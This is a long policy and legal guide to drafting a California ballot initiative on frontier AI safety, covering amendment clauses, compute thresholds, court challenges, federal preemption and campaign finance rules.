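Under article II, section 10(c) of the *California Constitution*, legislators need voters' approval to change an initiative statute "unless the initiative statute permits amendment or repeal without the electors' approval." The sponsors therefore decide how hard their law will be to change.

A drafting mistake in a ballot initiative can last for years if the initiative has no amendment clause. Suppose voters pass an AI law in November 2028, and by January engineers notice that a definition leaves out an important kind of model. Legislators would have to put the correction on a statewide ballot, probably in 2030, and someone would have to pay for another campaign. AI companies that benefited from the mistake could spend money to keep it.

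### Amendment clauses compared

Amendment clauses usually require a two-thirds vote, but they vary a good deal. The table compares five, including those in *Business and Professions Code section 7465*, part of Proposition 22, and *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), which voters passed as Proposition 24. The last two come from AI measures filed for 2026: the merged chatbot act and Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), the proposal for an AI Safety Commission.

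| Measure | Votes needed in the Assembly (80) and Senate (40) | What the change must do | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 103 (1988), insurance rates | Two thirds: 54 and 27 | "further its purposes" | – |
| Proposition 22 (2020), app-based drivers | Seven eighths: 70 and 35 | Be "consistent with" the law and further its purpose | Final text public for 12 business days before a vote |
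| Proposition 24 (2020), data privacy | Majority: 41 and 21 | "further the purpose and intent of this act" | – |
| Merged chatbot act (2026) | Two thirds: 54 and 27 | "further the purposes of the measure" | – |
| Oldham's commission (2026) | Two thirds: 54 and 27 | "further its purposes" | Voters must approve any change that narrows coverage or weakens enforcement |

Under Proposition 22, six state senators can block any amendment by the legislature. The app companies wrote that no change to the section classifying drivers as independent contractors would further the law's purpose, so legislators can't change that section without another popular vote. They also listed kinds of future law that would count as amendments, but a state appeals court struck down that list in 2023.

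The requirement that amendments further an initiative's purpose has probably done more to protect initiatives than the size of the legislative majority needed to amend them, judging by the history of Proposition 103. Sponsors tend to argue about the size of the majority.

### How judges decide what furthers the purpose

Proposition 103 cut rates for many kinds of insurance by at least 20 percent and required the state's insurance commissioner to approve later changes. It covered surety insurance, which pays out if, say, a builder fails to finish a job. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Amwest and four other surety companies lobbied for an exemption, and in 1990 legislators granted one. Voter Revolt, the group that drafted Proposition 103, sued to overturn the exemption.

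In *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (1995), the California Supreme Court began by presuming that the legislature had acted within its powers. It would uphold the exemption if "by any reasonable construction" it furthered the purposes of Proposition 103, but the exemption failed even this seemingly easy test.

The judges looked for the initiative's purposes in its own statement of them, the rest of its text, the law it had replaced and the official voter guide. The statement described the purposes in general terms, as protecting consumers and encouraging competition. The judges concluded that voters had wanted lower rates and advance approval of increases for every kind of insurance the law covered. Exempting one kind from both requirements did not advance either purpose.

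Legislators had declared that they were merely clarifying whether the initiative applied to surety insurance, but the court said it plainly did. Amwest also argued that the exemption would free the commissioner to concentrate on car insurance, which voters cared about more. The court responded that voters had chosen to give the commissioner more work, and that a heavy workload should be handled by adding staff.

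A legislature that wanted to exempt models used only inside AI companies might use the same excuse, that inspectors are busy. If the initiative clearly covered those models, *Amwest* would be a strong precedent against the exemption.

Even Proposition 22's seven-eighths rule would not have stopped the surety exemption, because both houses had passed it unanimously. The purpose condition did stop it, but only after five years, during which a trial judge upheld the exemption and someone had to pay the lawyers. Donors who rely on a purpose condition should set aside money for an organisation that can still sue several years after the election.

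A purpose clause can also stop legislators from making a law stricter. OpenAI's original chatbot measure, filed by Hiltachk, gave its purpose as ensuring that the 2025 chatbot law "is implemented as intended", and its findings included a complaint about opponents who impede innovation. Although the measure also mentioned updates to keep pace with technology, a company could have argued that a later law requiring audits did not further the measure's purposes.

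A new law can count as an amendment to an initiative even if it never mentions the initiative. According to SCOCAblog's *The Blattner doctrine*, courts treat any statute that operates within an initiative's scope as an amendment of it. A vaguely written AI initiative could therefore give companies a way to challenge the next safety bill. The initiative's sponsors can reduce this risk by stating that the measure sets a minimum and that legislators may add stricter rules by an ordinary vote.

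### A worked example: the 10^26 threshold

Many proposals use computation to decide which AI models to regulate. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications, during training. SB 53, California's existing frontier law, uses this number, but legislators can change SB 53 whenever they like. Imagine an initiative with no amendment clause that says:

> No developer may offer a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the public in California without an independent audit.

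A standard estimate of training computation is 6 times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the rule covers it.

Now suppose better methods cut the computation needed for any given ability by two thirds each year. After two years, a developer could build an equally capable model with a ninth of the computation. The table adds other cases, all with invented figures.

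| Model | Operations in training | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A: leading model in 2028 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| B: equally capable model in 2030 | 1.3 × 10^25 | No |
| C: small model trained on A's answers | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| D: model that gets its best results by working on a problem for days | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| E: weather forecasting model in 2030 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes |

Even without any lobbying, by 2030 the rule would not cover B, C or D, any of which might be as dangerous as A, but it would require an audit of a weather forecaster.

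A better draft would keep the number as a starting point and give someone the power to change it:

1. **Coverage.** This act covers any model that a developer trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the training of any earlier model of the developer's own on which it built the model, or whose outputs it used as training material.
2. **Updates.** The agency may change this number by regulation, and may add tests of what a model can do. It may exempt a type of model only after publishing evidence that the type poses none of the dangers listed in this act.
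3. **Review.** The agency must publish a review of the number and the tests by July 1 each year. If it misses the date, the number falls by half until it publishes the review.
4. **Amendment.** The legislature may amend this act by majority vote to further its purposes. Any amendment that exempts a developer or a type of model, or reduces a penalty, also needs voters' approval.

Under this draft, the agency could lower the number to cover B, add a test to cover D, and exempt E. If A's developer also made C, the rule would cover C immediately. If another company made C, the agency would need a test of abilities to cover it. The draft could also count models made by other companies, but it would then cover thousands of small firms that train on the answers of a big company's model, which opponents could easily use in advertisements.

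The halving rule is a bit crude, but it is meant to make companies want the agency to finish its review on time. Under most laws, a regulated company gains from delay.

The commission Oldham proposed would have had to update its definition of a frontier model at least once a year, and within 90 days if new abilities appeared that the definition did not account for. Four of the seven commissioners could have started an emergency revision, which would have expired after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it through the normal process.

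Yet even this draft contained criteria that were out of date when Oldham filed them. Until the commission wrote its own rules, a developer would have had to report an improvement of 20 percent or more on any of four named tests, including MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Leading models already scored around 90 percent on MMLU, so a 20 percent improvement would have required an impossible score of about 108 percent. The commission could have named newer tests, and the draft had other triggers, such as operating for more than 24 hours without human approval. Still, this problem is a good reason to keep the names of particular tests out of a statute.

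### Delegating to an agency: California's privacy regulator

An update power is only as good as the body that holds it. Proposition 24 created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which is the closest precedent for an AI regulator set up by California voters. (Its sponsors had used an earlier initiative to bargain for the privacy law that it enforces.)

Some of the agency's design was good. *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* gave it $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living, so the agency did not have to persuade legislators to fund it. It could demand documents, audit companies and fine them up to $7,500 for each intentional violation. Board members had to wait a year after leaving the agency before working for a company it had recently pursued.

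The appointment rules gave the board less independence. The governor chooses the chair and one other member of the five-person board, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker choose one each. Members serve "at the pleasure of" whoever appointed them, so a governor can dismiss two at any time for any reason.

Proposition 24 also ordered the agency to write final rules by July 1, 2022, on automated decisions, such as those made by software that screens job applicants. The rules had to give people rights to opt out and to get "meaningful information about the logic" behind a decision. The text did not define automated decisions in any detail.

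The agency finished these rules in September 2025, more than three years late. Earlier drafts covered software that only helped a person decide, and advertising based on people's behaviour. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the cost. In April 2025 Governor Newsom wrote to the agency's board to warn against rules that went too far. The following month the board removed the advertising provisions and limited the rules to software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment. Businesses have until January 2027, over six years after the vote, to comply.

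It is hard to say how much of this the governor caused. Alastair Mactaggart, the main sponsor of Proposition 24, sat on the board and had also argued that the drafts went beyond what voters approved. The initiative's own principles required regulators to give "attention to the impact on business and innovation", so critics could cite the law itself. But the rules became weaker without any legislator voting to weaken them, and the amendment clause did not protect against that.

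Oldham's measure would have made it harder for a governor to interfere. Commissioners would have served staggered six-year terms and could have been removed only for causes such as neglect or bias towards the companies. The measure would have barred anyone with more than $250,000 invested in a single frontier company from serving, and banned former commissioners from working for such companies for five years. It would also have allowed higher pay than the state normally offers, which an AI regulator would need in order to hire people whom AI companies also want.

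The commission would have been funded by fees of up to 0.5 percent of each developer's California revenue, capped at $20 million per developer. Five developers paying the maximum would have provided $100 million a year, ten times the privacy agency's guaranteed budget before inflation. That is enough to hire serious technical staff, but the commission would have lost a fifth of that money if one of the five had left the state.

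None of this prevents delay, and an agency that misses a deadline by three years would be nearly useless for regulating AI. The best protection is to put a rule in the statute, like the 10^26 threshold in the redraft, that applies from the first day and stays in force until the agency replaces it.

### The case for a law that legislators can't change

Many consumer advocates would consider this flexibility a mistake. They think an initiative should be hard to change, because the companies it regulates will keep lobbying long after voters stop paying attention.

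Proposition 103 is good evidence for their view. Consumer Watchdog, which defends the measure, lists attempts by surety and credit insurers in 1990 and by insurance agents in 1993 to rewrite it through the legislature. Mercury Insurance later sought a change to let insurers charge previously uninsured drivers more, but an appeals court rejected it in *Foundation for Taxpayer etc. Rights v. Garamendi*. The initiative's defenders have won important cases, but only because its text contained terms they could enforce.

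Privacy campaigners had the same worry. According to Proposition 24's findings, legislators considered many bills in 2019 to amend the state's privacy law before it had taken effect, some of which would have weakened it significantly. In the California Secretary of State's voter guide, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media signed the supporting argument, which accused big corporations of "spending millions lobbying to weaken our laws." Even so, the sponsors chose a simple-majority threshold for amendments and relied on the purpose condition to block bad ones.

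The privacy agency's experience strengthens the case for a rigid statute, because business groups and the governor could try to influence how the agency used its discretion. They would have found it much harder to narrow a detailed rule on automated decisions written into Proposition 24 itself.

A rigid rule works better for hens' cages than for AI, because a rule about AI weakens as training methods improve, even if nobody amends it. After a few years in the worked example, AI companies would be defending the original wording. They could use section 10(c) to block a correction, just as Voter Revolt used it to block an exemption.

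A sensible compromise is to fix the duties in the statute and let an agency adjust the measurements. Voters could require an independent audit before release, say who chooses the auditor, and set the penalties, and only another vote could change these terms. The agency would decide which tests the auditor runs and which models are powerful enough to need an audit. Companies would still lobby the agency over the details of the audit, but they could not avoid it altogether.

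### Common drafting errors and how to catch them

Experienced lawyers make mistakes in initiatives too. Some are harmless because they would not confuse a court. Proposition 24 lets legislators raise the pay of members of the "California Consumer Privacy Agency", which does not exist, and elsewhere refers to money for "the commission" instead of the agency. OpenAI's first chatbot measure has no section 3.

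Other errors can defeat a provision:

- **No deadline.** In the merged chatbot act, submitted by Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, audits would have begun "not less than 180 days after" the attorney general adopted regulations. The act set no date for the regulations and no latest date for the audits, so they might never have started.
- **A default that rewards delay.** Under Oldham's measure, an expansion of a model's abilities would have counted as approved if the commission missed its deadline. Companies could have sent a new, half-staffed commission several requests at once.
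- **An easy exit.** Oldham's measure applied only to companies with their main frontier laboratory or at least 100 frontier AI staff in California. A company with 90 staff there could have sold its models to every Californian without being covered.
- **A definition that cancels a duty.** The merged chatbot act's narrow definition of "severe harm" might have done this to several of its broader protections.
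- **Unrelated parts.** A popular extra, such as a ban on phones in schools, can give opponents grounds to sue under the single-subject rule.

California gives sponsors one official chance to fix such problems. They may amend the text during the 30-day public comment period and for five days afterward, as long as the changes are "reasonably germane to the theme, purpose, and subject" of the original. Oldham filed on December 1 and submitted a new version on January 5, the last possible day. OpenAI used this procedure to replace a four-page measure with the 13-page text it had negotiated with Common Sense Media, so the limit on changes is evidently not very strict.

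Sponsors shouldn't rely on public comments to find their mistakes, though. Opponents read the text too, and a company that spots a loophole has good reason to keep quiet about it until the law passes. If it finds an embarrassing error, it can save that for its ads against the measure.

Most of the checking therefore has to happen before filing. Any 25 voters can ask the Legislative Counsel, the office that drafts bills for legislators, to help prepare an initiative that has a reasonable chance of reaching the ballot. Sponsors could also hire a second law firm to look for ways around the text, as a developer's lawyers would. Engineers could decide which of 20 real models the law should cover, then check whether the definitions cover the same ones. They could then repeat the test with models they expect in three years, like the ones in the table.

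If the sponsors find a serious error after the amendment period, they can still refile before they collect signatures. Refiling costs another $2,000, and judging by Oldham's filing, the attorney general would take about nine weeks to issue a title and summary. This is much cheaper than a second statewide campaign, so a group aiming for November 2028 could file a first version early in 2027 and expect to discard it.

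## Surviving challenges in court

AI companies can sue to keep a measure off the ballot, and if voters approve it they can sue again to overturn it. Some claims would threaten the whole measure and others only one part. Imagine a California initiative statute with three provisions:

- **Safety testing.** No developer may offer a frontier model in California until an independent auditor has tested it for dangerous abilities.
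- **Incident reporting.** A developer must tell the state within three days if someone steals a model or the developer loses control of one.
- **Training cap.** No developer may use more than 10^27 operations to train a model in California.

### Removal before the vote

California courts usually hear challenges to an initiative after the election, but they hear them earlier if voters may lack the power to adopt the measure.

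One ground for removing an initiative from the ballot is violation of the single-subject rule. The California Supreme Court requires only that a measure's parts be reasonably germane to a common theme, and it has allowed some very broad measures. But in *Senate v. Jones* (1999), it removed an initiative that would have restricted state officers' pay and transferred redistricting from legislators to the court itself. The sponsors said both parts dealt with legislators' self-interest, but the judges thought a theme that loose could connect almost anything. They also held that they could not save such a measure by cutting out one part.

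The three sample provisions should pass this test, since all address the dangers of frontier models. Adding an unrelated provision, such as a school phone ban, would put all three at risk.

An initiative can amend the California constitution but can't revise it. A constitutional convention or two-thirds of both houses of the legislature must propose a revision before it goes to voters. Justice Goodwin Liu (2024), in *Legislature of the State of California v. Weber*, explained that a measure is a revision if it would substantially alter the basic framework of government, even if its text is short.

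*Weber* concerned a tax amendment proposed by Hiltachk, the lawyer who later filed OpenAI's chatbot measure. The amendment would have required voters to approve every new or higher state tax, and legislators to approve fees that agencies can now set themselves. It would also have cancelled taxes and fees adopted since January 2022 unless officials adopted them again under the new rules. The court unanimously ruled that it was a revision and ordered the secretary of state to leave it off the ballot.

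The sponsors qualified the measure in February 2023, and the legislature and Governor Newsom sued that September. The court ruled on June 20, 2024, a week before the ballot became final and long after the sponsors had paid for their signatures. Opponents of an AI measure would have little reason to sue earlier, so donors need an independent legal opinion before they pay for a petition drive.

An initiative statute avoids the revision problem because it leaves the constitution unchanged. A constitutional amendment that capped training would probably be safe too, since it would regulate companies without reorganising the government. The risk would be greater if the amendment gave an AI commission powers that belong to legislators or judges, for example by barring courts from reviewing the commission's shutdown orders.

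Courts can also remove an initiative from the ballot if it doesn't make law. In 1984 the California Supreme Court removed one that directed legislators to ask Congress for a convention on a balanced budget amendment. An initiative that only urged Congress to negotiate an international pause on AI would probably fail for the same reason.

A severability clause, which asks judges to keep the valid parts of a law if they strike down others, doesn't help before an election. Liu found no precedent for cutting parts out of a measure at that point. The people who signed the petition wanted a vote on the whole text. If judges could cut parts before the vote, sponsors might attract signatures with a popular but unlawful promise, knowing that a judge would delete it later.

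### State law after the vote

*Castellanos v. State of California*, the case over Proposition 22, is the best recent guide to challenges under state law. Drivers and a union sued in February 2021, three months after the vote. They relied on a clause of the state constitution that gives the legislature "plenary power, unlimited by any provision of this Constitution" over workers' compensation. Proposition 22 treated drivers as independent contractors, who have no right to workers' compensation. The challengers argued that voters could not take away that right by an ordinary statute.

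A trial judge agreed and struck down the whole measure. A divided appeals court reversed that decision in 2023, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the contractor rule in July 2024. *Castellanos v. State of California* (Liu, 2024) concluded that the legislature's power over workers' compensation was not exclusive, so voters could make law on the same subject. It also concluded that voters could undo what legislators had already done, because otherwise the legislature would gain a "first-mover advantage."

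This is good news for AI safety donors. The California constitution has no clause giving legislators unlimited power over AI, so an opponent of an AI initiative would have a weaker argument than the drivers had. Voters could also replace parts of SB 53 or of any law that Becerra signs before 2028.

The court did not decide how far Proposition 22 restricts the legislature. Legislators might still be able to give drivers workers' compensation without another popular vote, and the seven-eighths requirement for other amendments might be invalid on that subject. Liu left both questions open until legislators pass such a law and someone challenges it. Sponsors of an AI measure therefore can't assume that a very strict amendment clause will hold just because Proposition 22 survived.

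A lesser-known clause of the California constitution, which matters more for drafting, bars an initiative from naming a person to hold an office or identifying a private corporation to perform a function or have a power or duty. In 1989 the California Supreme Court used this clause to strike down the part of Proposition 103 that would have set up a nonprofit corporation to represent insurance customers. An AI measure that named a particular testing organisation as the official auditor would have the same defect. Sponsors would have to set qualifications for auditors and let a state agency choose among those who qualify.

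### Burdens on interstate commerce

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

The pork industry used this rule against Proposition 12, the farm animal measure, in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost. The producers accepted that the law treated Californian and out-of-state pork alike, but argued that it was unlawful because its practical effect was to control how farmers elsewhere raised pigs. All nine justices of the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that such an effect almost always makes a law invalid.

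The producers also argued that the law's costs to interstate trade clearly outweighed its benefits. They lost five to four on this argument, but the five in the majority did not agree on why.

| Justices | Had the producers plausibly claimed a substantial burden on interstate trade? | Can judges weigh that burden against a moral benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
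| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

The pork producers needed five justices to agree both that the burden might be substantial and that judges could weigh it against the law's benefits. Five accepted the first point and six the second, but only four accepted both. An AI company could therefore win if it convinced Sotomayor or Kagan that its burden was heavier than the producers'.

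Of the three provisions, the safety testing rule is the most vulnerable to this argument, because developers would say that they can't make a separate model for California and that the rule would delay releases nationwide. However, its benefit is easier to defend than Proposition 12's. Much of the case for Proposition 12 was moral, whereas the testing rule is meant to protect Californians from physical harm, which judges are used to weighing against cost. Incident reporting costs little, so a challenge to it on this ground would probably fail.

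The training cap is fairly safe because it applies only to training inside California. If the sponsors extended it to any company that does business in California, to keep developers from moving the work to Texas, the law would control training in Texas even for models that nobody in California used. *Ross* offers little protection for that rule because Proposition 12 regulated only what companies sold in California. Prohibiting the sale in California of models that exceed the cap would be a safer way to reach some of the same training.

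### Free speech

Companies often challenge disclosure laws as compelled speech. States can generally require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, but have much less power to make them give opinions on contested subjects.

In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked part of a state law on children's online safety. That part required websites to report whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The judges thought this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about harmful speech and act as censors for the state. A month later the same court ruled against a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism.

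States have also won some of these cases. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages, a ruling that may help sponsors of a measure on children and chatbots. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI had argued that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets.

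The sample incident reporting rule should survive a court challenge if it requires developers to report facts, such as which model was stolen and when. It would be harder to defend if it also required them to publish their opinions of how likely their models were to cause a catastrophe.

A company might challenge the testing rule by arguing that a model's answers are speech and that a state can't require permission before publication. The sponsors would have a good reply if the audit covered abilities such as breaking into computer networks, but a poor one if it covered political bias or misinformation. The training cap limits computation regardless of what a model writes, so even a judge who thought training was speech would probably apply a more lenient test.

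### Conflict with federal law

A law that voters pass has the same rank as any other state law, so a valid federal law overrides it, which is called preemption. Congress can expressly override state rules in a law. Courts can also find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law would obstruct Congress's goals.

Preemption claims can delay an initiative for years even if they fail. In 2020, 75 percent of Massachusetts voters approved a right-to-repair measure that required carmakers to give owners and independent garages access to the data that cars transmit wirelessly. The carmakers' trade association sued within weeks, arguing that federal laws on vehicle safety and emissions overrode it. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the measure while the case was pending, and enforcement did not begin until June 2023.

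That same month, the federal agency for road safety told carmakers not to comply, because open access might let hackers take control of cars. Two months later, the agency accepted a version that used short-range wireless connections. A federal judge ruled for the state in February 2025, more than four years after the vote, and the carmakers appealed. An AI company could gain a lot from a similar delay, since it might release several generations of models in that time.

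A ballot measure that survives one lawsuit can still be challenged on different grounds. In July 2025, two years after *Ross*, the Justice Department sued California over its rules on hens' cages. It relied on a 1970 federal law that bars states from adding their own standards for the quality or condition of eggs. The pork producers in *Ross* had lost an argument about interstate commerce, so their case did not settle whether federal law overrode the egg rules.

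### The federal campaign against state AI laws

As of December 2026, no general federal law overrides state rules on frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts to override them in the past year as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), none of which is a statute.

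President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The attorney general announced the task force on January 9 in a memo to staff, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Opponents of an initiative could warn voters about losing that money even if the government never withheld it.

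The task force can't cancel a state law on its own. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must identify the law, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must then block it. The Commerce Department was due to publish its list of onerous laws by March 11, 2026, but had not done so as of late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

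Even so, on April 24 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI had filed against Colorado on April 9 over a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department argued that Colorado's law forced developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026).

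Colorado replaced the law with a milder one on May 14, before any judge had ruled. In July the FTC still cited the original law as an example of one that federal rules could override. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed it. In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*).

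These cases are weak evidence of how a frontier safety measure would do in court. The equal protection argument would not work against the three sample provisions, which have nothing to do with race, sex or religion. Jenner & Block noted that the department's complaint against Colorado did not mention effects on interstate trade, an argument that would apply better to a safety measure. But Colorado gave way without a ruling, so a lawsuit can work just by worrying legislators, though California's legislators could not give up a voter-approved law so easily.

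ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that many states were undeterred and were increasingly passing AI laws.

### What Congress might do

Congress could override state AI laws far more effectively than the president can. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced a version of it, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

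The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own AI purchases. They could also enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which means federal law would set a minimum and states could keep laws that protect people more. In the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised the full text later. Democrats take control of the House in January, so this version has better prospects there than the July one. The table compares what each version would probably do to the sample provisions.

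| Provision | July 2026 text | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety testing | Overridden | Survives if stricter than the federal rule |
| Incident reporting | Overridden, except for rules protecting minors | Survives if stricter than the federal rule |
| Training cap | Probably survives if it is a flat limit; overridden if companies can exceed it with an outside body's approval | Uncertain, because a cap is a different kind of rule |

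The harshest provision, the flat limit, might survive the July text even though the two milder ones would not. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the auditing area to include any requirement for "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of training a model. A flat limit involves no approval, so it falls outside that definition. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), supports this reading with its statement that the bill "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies".

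A company would still have an argument against the cap. The bill would let federal officials suspend work for 90 days at a time on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it includes a test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its dangers. Even though the bill doesn't mention caps, the company could argue that a permanent state limit obstructs this more flexible federal system.

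If the July bill displaced state rules, it would still provide some safety protections. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors, who would report at least every six months and also examine models that companies use only internally. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. If Congress passed and enforced all that, the sample testing rule would add little. A law that replaced state rules with weaker duties would be a worse outcome for donors. A bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would also override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, in exchange for safety protocols and reports to the Department of Homeland Security, according to a summary from her office.

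Any of these bills that the current Congress does not enact within weeks will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January. Donors planning a 2028 vote would commit most of their money while Congress was still debating preemption. They could lower the risk by waiting to pay for signatures until the wording of the leading bill was clear.

### When the state won't defend the measure

The state attorney general normally defends laws that voters pass. In 2008 Californians passed Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage. When couples challenged it in federal court, the governor and attorney general declined to defend it. The measure's sponsors defended it instead and lost at trial, and the state chose not to appeal.

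In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the sponsors of California's Proposition 8 had no standing to appeal a trial judge's ruling against it, so the ruling stood. Federal courts require anyone who appeals to have a direct personal stake in the result, and the sponsors' stake was no different from that of any other citizen who wanted the law enforced. The California Supreme Court had said that state law allowed sponsors to speak for the state when officials would not, but the US Supreme Court held that this was not enough because the sponsors were accountable to nobody and the state had no control over them.

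An AI company would probably sue in federal court, because its best arguments come from federal law. If it won at trial, an attorney general who disliked the measure could end the case by not appealing. State courts are more willing to let a measure's sponsors defend it. In *Castellanos*, the campaign committee behind Proposition 22 defended the contractor rule alongside the attorney general all the way to the California Supreme Court.

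Donors could prepare for this in the text of the measure. The safest method is probably to create an AI agency with its own lawyers and the authority to defend the law on the state's behalf. In 2022 the US Supreme Court accepted that a state may let more than one of its officials defend its laws. A governor who controlled the agency's board could still stop it from appealing, which is another reason to give board members fixed terms.

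Another option is to make the sponsor an agent of the state to defend the measure in court. Proposition 60, a 2016 measure on condoms in pornographic films, included such a clause, and opponents attacked the sponsor for seeking a state job he would be hard to remove from. Voters rejected the measure.

### Limiting the damage

After an election, California judges will usually keep the valid parts of an initiative if those parts make sense on their own and voters would probably have wanted them anyway. A severability clause shows that the valid parts were meant to survive. For example, the California Supreme Court struck down the consumer corporation in Proposition 103 but left the cuts in insurance rates in place.

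A clause can also make a whole law depend on one provision. Most of Proposition 22's provisions can be struck down separately, but if a court invalidates any part of the contractor rule, the whole law falls. The app companies had agreed to provide drivers with minimum pay and health subsidies in return for that rule, and did not want to be left with only the costs. AI safety sponsors would instead want testing and reporting to survive a ruling against the training cap.

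Each provision then needs its own definitions and penalties. If the incident reporting rule applied only to models that had "passed an audit under section 2", a ruling against section 2 could leave the rule with no models to cover. The sponsors could also write fallbacks into the measure. If a court struck down the independent audit requirement, developers would have to run the same tests themselves. If Congress overrode both requirements, state agencies could buy AI only from developers that had passed an independent audit, which the FRONTIER Act's exception for state purchasing would appear to allow.

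## Who may give, how much, and what must be disclosed

Donors can give as much as they like to a ballot measure committee, the registered body that raises and spends money for or against a measure. Sergey Brin gave $102 million to the committee that led the opposition to California's billionaire tax, but could have given a candidate for governor no more than $39,200 in the same election. For ballot measure committees, California relies on disclosure instead of contribution limits. The tighter restrictions come from federal tax law and bans on foreign money.

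### Why gifts have no limit

Massachusetts once barred companies from spending money on ballot questions that did not materially affect their business. In 1976 First National Bank of Boston and four other companies wanted to advertise against a graduated income tax, and they sued when the state's attorney general told them it would be illegal. The US Supreme Court struck down the law in 1978. A candidate who takes a large gift can return the favour once in office, but the justices held that the risk of corruption in candidate elections "simply is not present in a popular vote on a public issue," according to the Federal Election Commission's case summary, *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*.

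Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to limits on the size of gifts. Voters in Berkeley, California, had capped gifts to ballot measure committees at $250. Citizens Against Rent Control accepted nine gifts above the cap, and the city ordered it to hand over the $18,600 excess. The court held that the cap violated freedom of speech and association, pointing out that a rich person acting alone could still spend without limit, while people who pooled their money could not. Berkeley had argued that the cap helped voters learn who was behind a campaign. The court thought disclosure was protection enough, since the city already published donors' names in local newspapers, and added that legislation could outlaw anonymous gifts.

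The argument about corruption has a weakness, because a donor can offer to pay for a petition drive if the sponsors add a clause that benefits the donor. The favour then comes before the vote, though voters can at least read the clause. The lack of limits is harder to defend for committees that politicians control. The Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces California's campaign finance law, confirms in *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings* that gifts to these committees are also unlimited. In the 2026 cycle, a donor could give a state senate candidate only $5,900 per election, but could give $1 million to a ballot measure committee that the same candidate controlled.

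### Registering and reporting in California

A group becomes a ballot measure committee once it receives $2,000 in a calendar year to support or oppose a measure, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Ballot Measure Committees Campaign Disclosure Manual 3* (2024). It must register within 10 days, name its treasurer and the people who run it, and pay $50 a year.

In California, the duty to report starts only when the sponsors begin circulating petitions, because state law does not treat a proposal as a measure until then. Once circulation begins, the committee must also disclose earlier gifts from people who knew what the money was for. It does not have to report the cost of drafting the text or of a feasibility poll, unless it used the poll to persuade voters.

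Donors can therefore explore an initiative in private, but its opponents can also prepare to fight it in private. AI companies could raise $50 million against a measure while its sponsors were still drafting it, and the public might not learn of the money until the petitions appeared.

The table shows the main deadlines for a committee supporting a measure in November 2028. It combines the Fair Political Practices Commission's *2027 Filing Schedule for Committees Primarily Formed to Support/Oppose State Measures* (2026) with the election-year rules in the commission's *Filing Schedule for Committees Primarily Formed to Support/Oppose State Measures* (2025), which covered the 2026 vote.

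| What the committee must report | When it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Each gift of $5,000 or more | Until 90 days before the election | 10 business days |
| All income and spending in 2027 | During 2027 | April 30, August 2, November 1 and January 31, 2028 |
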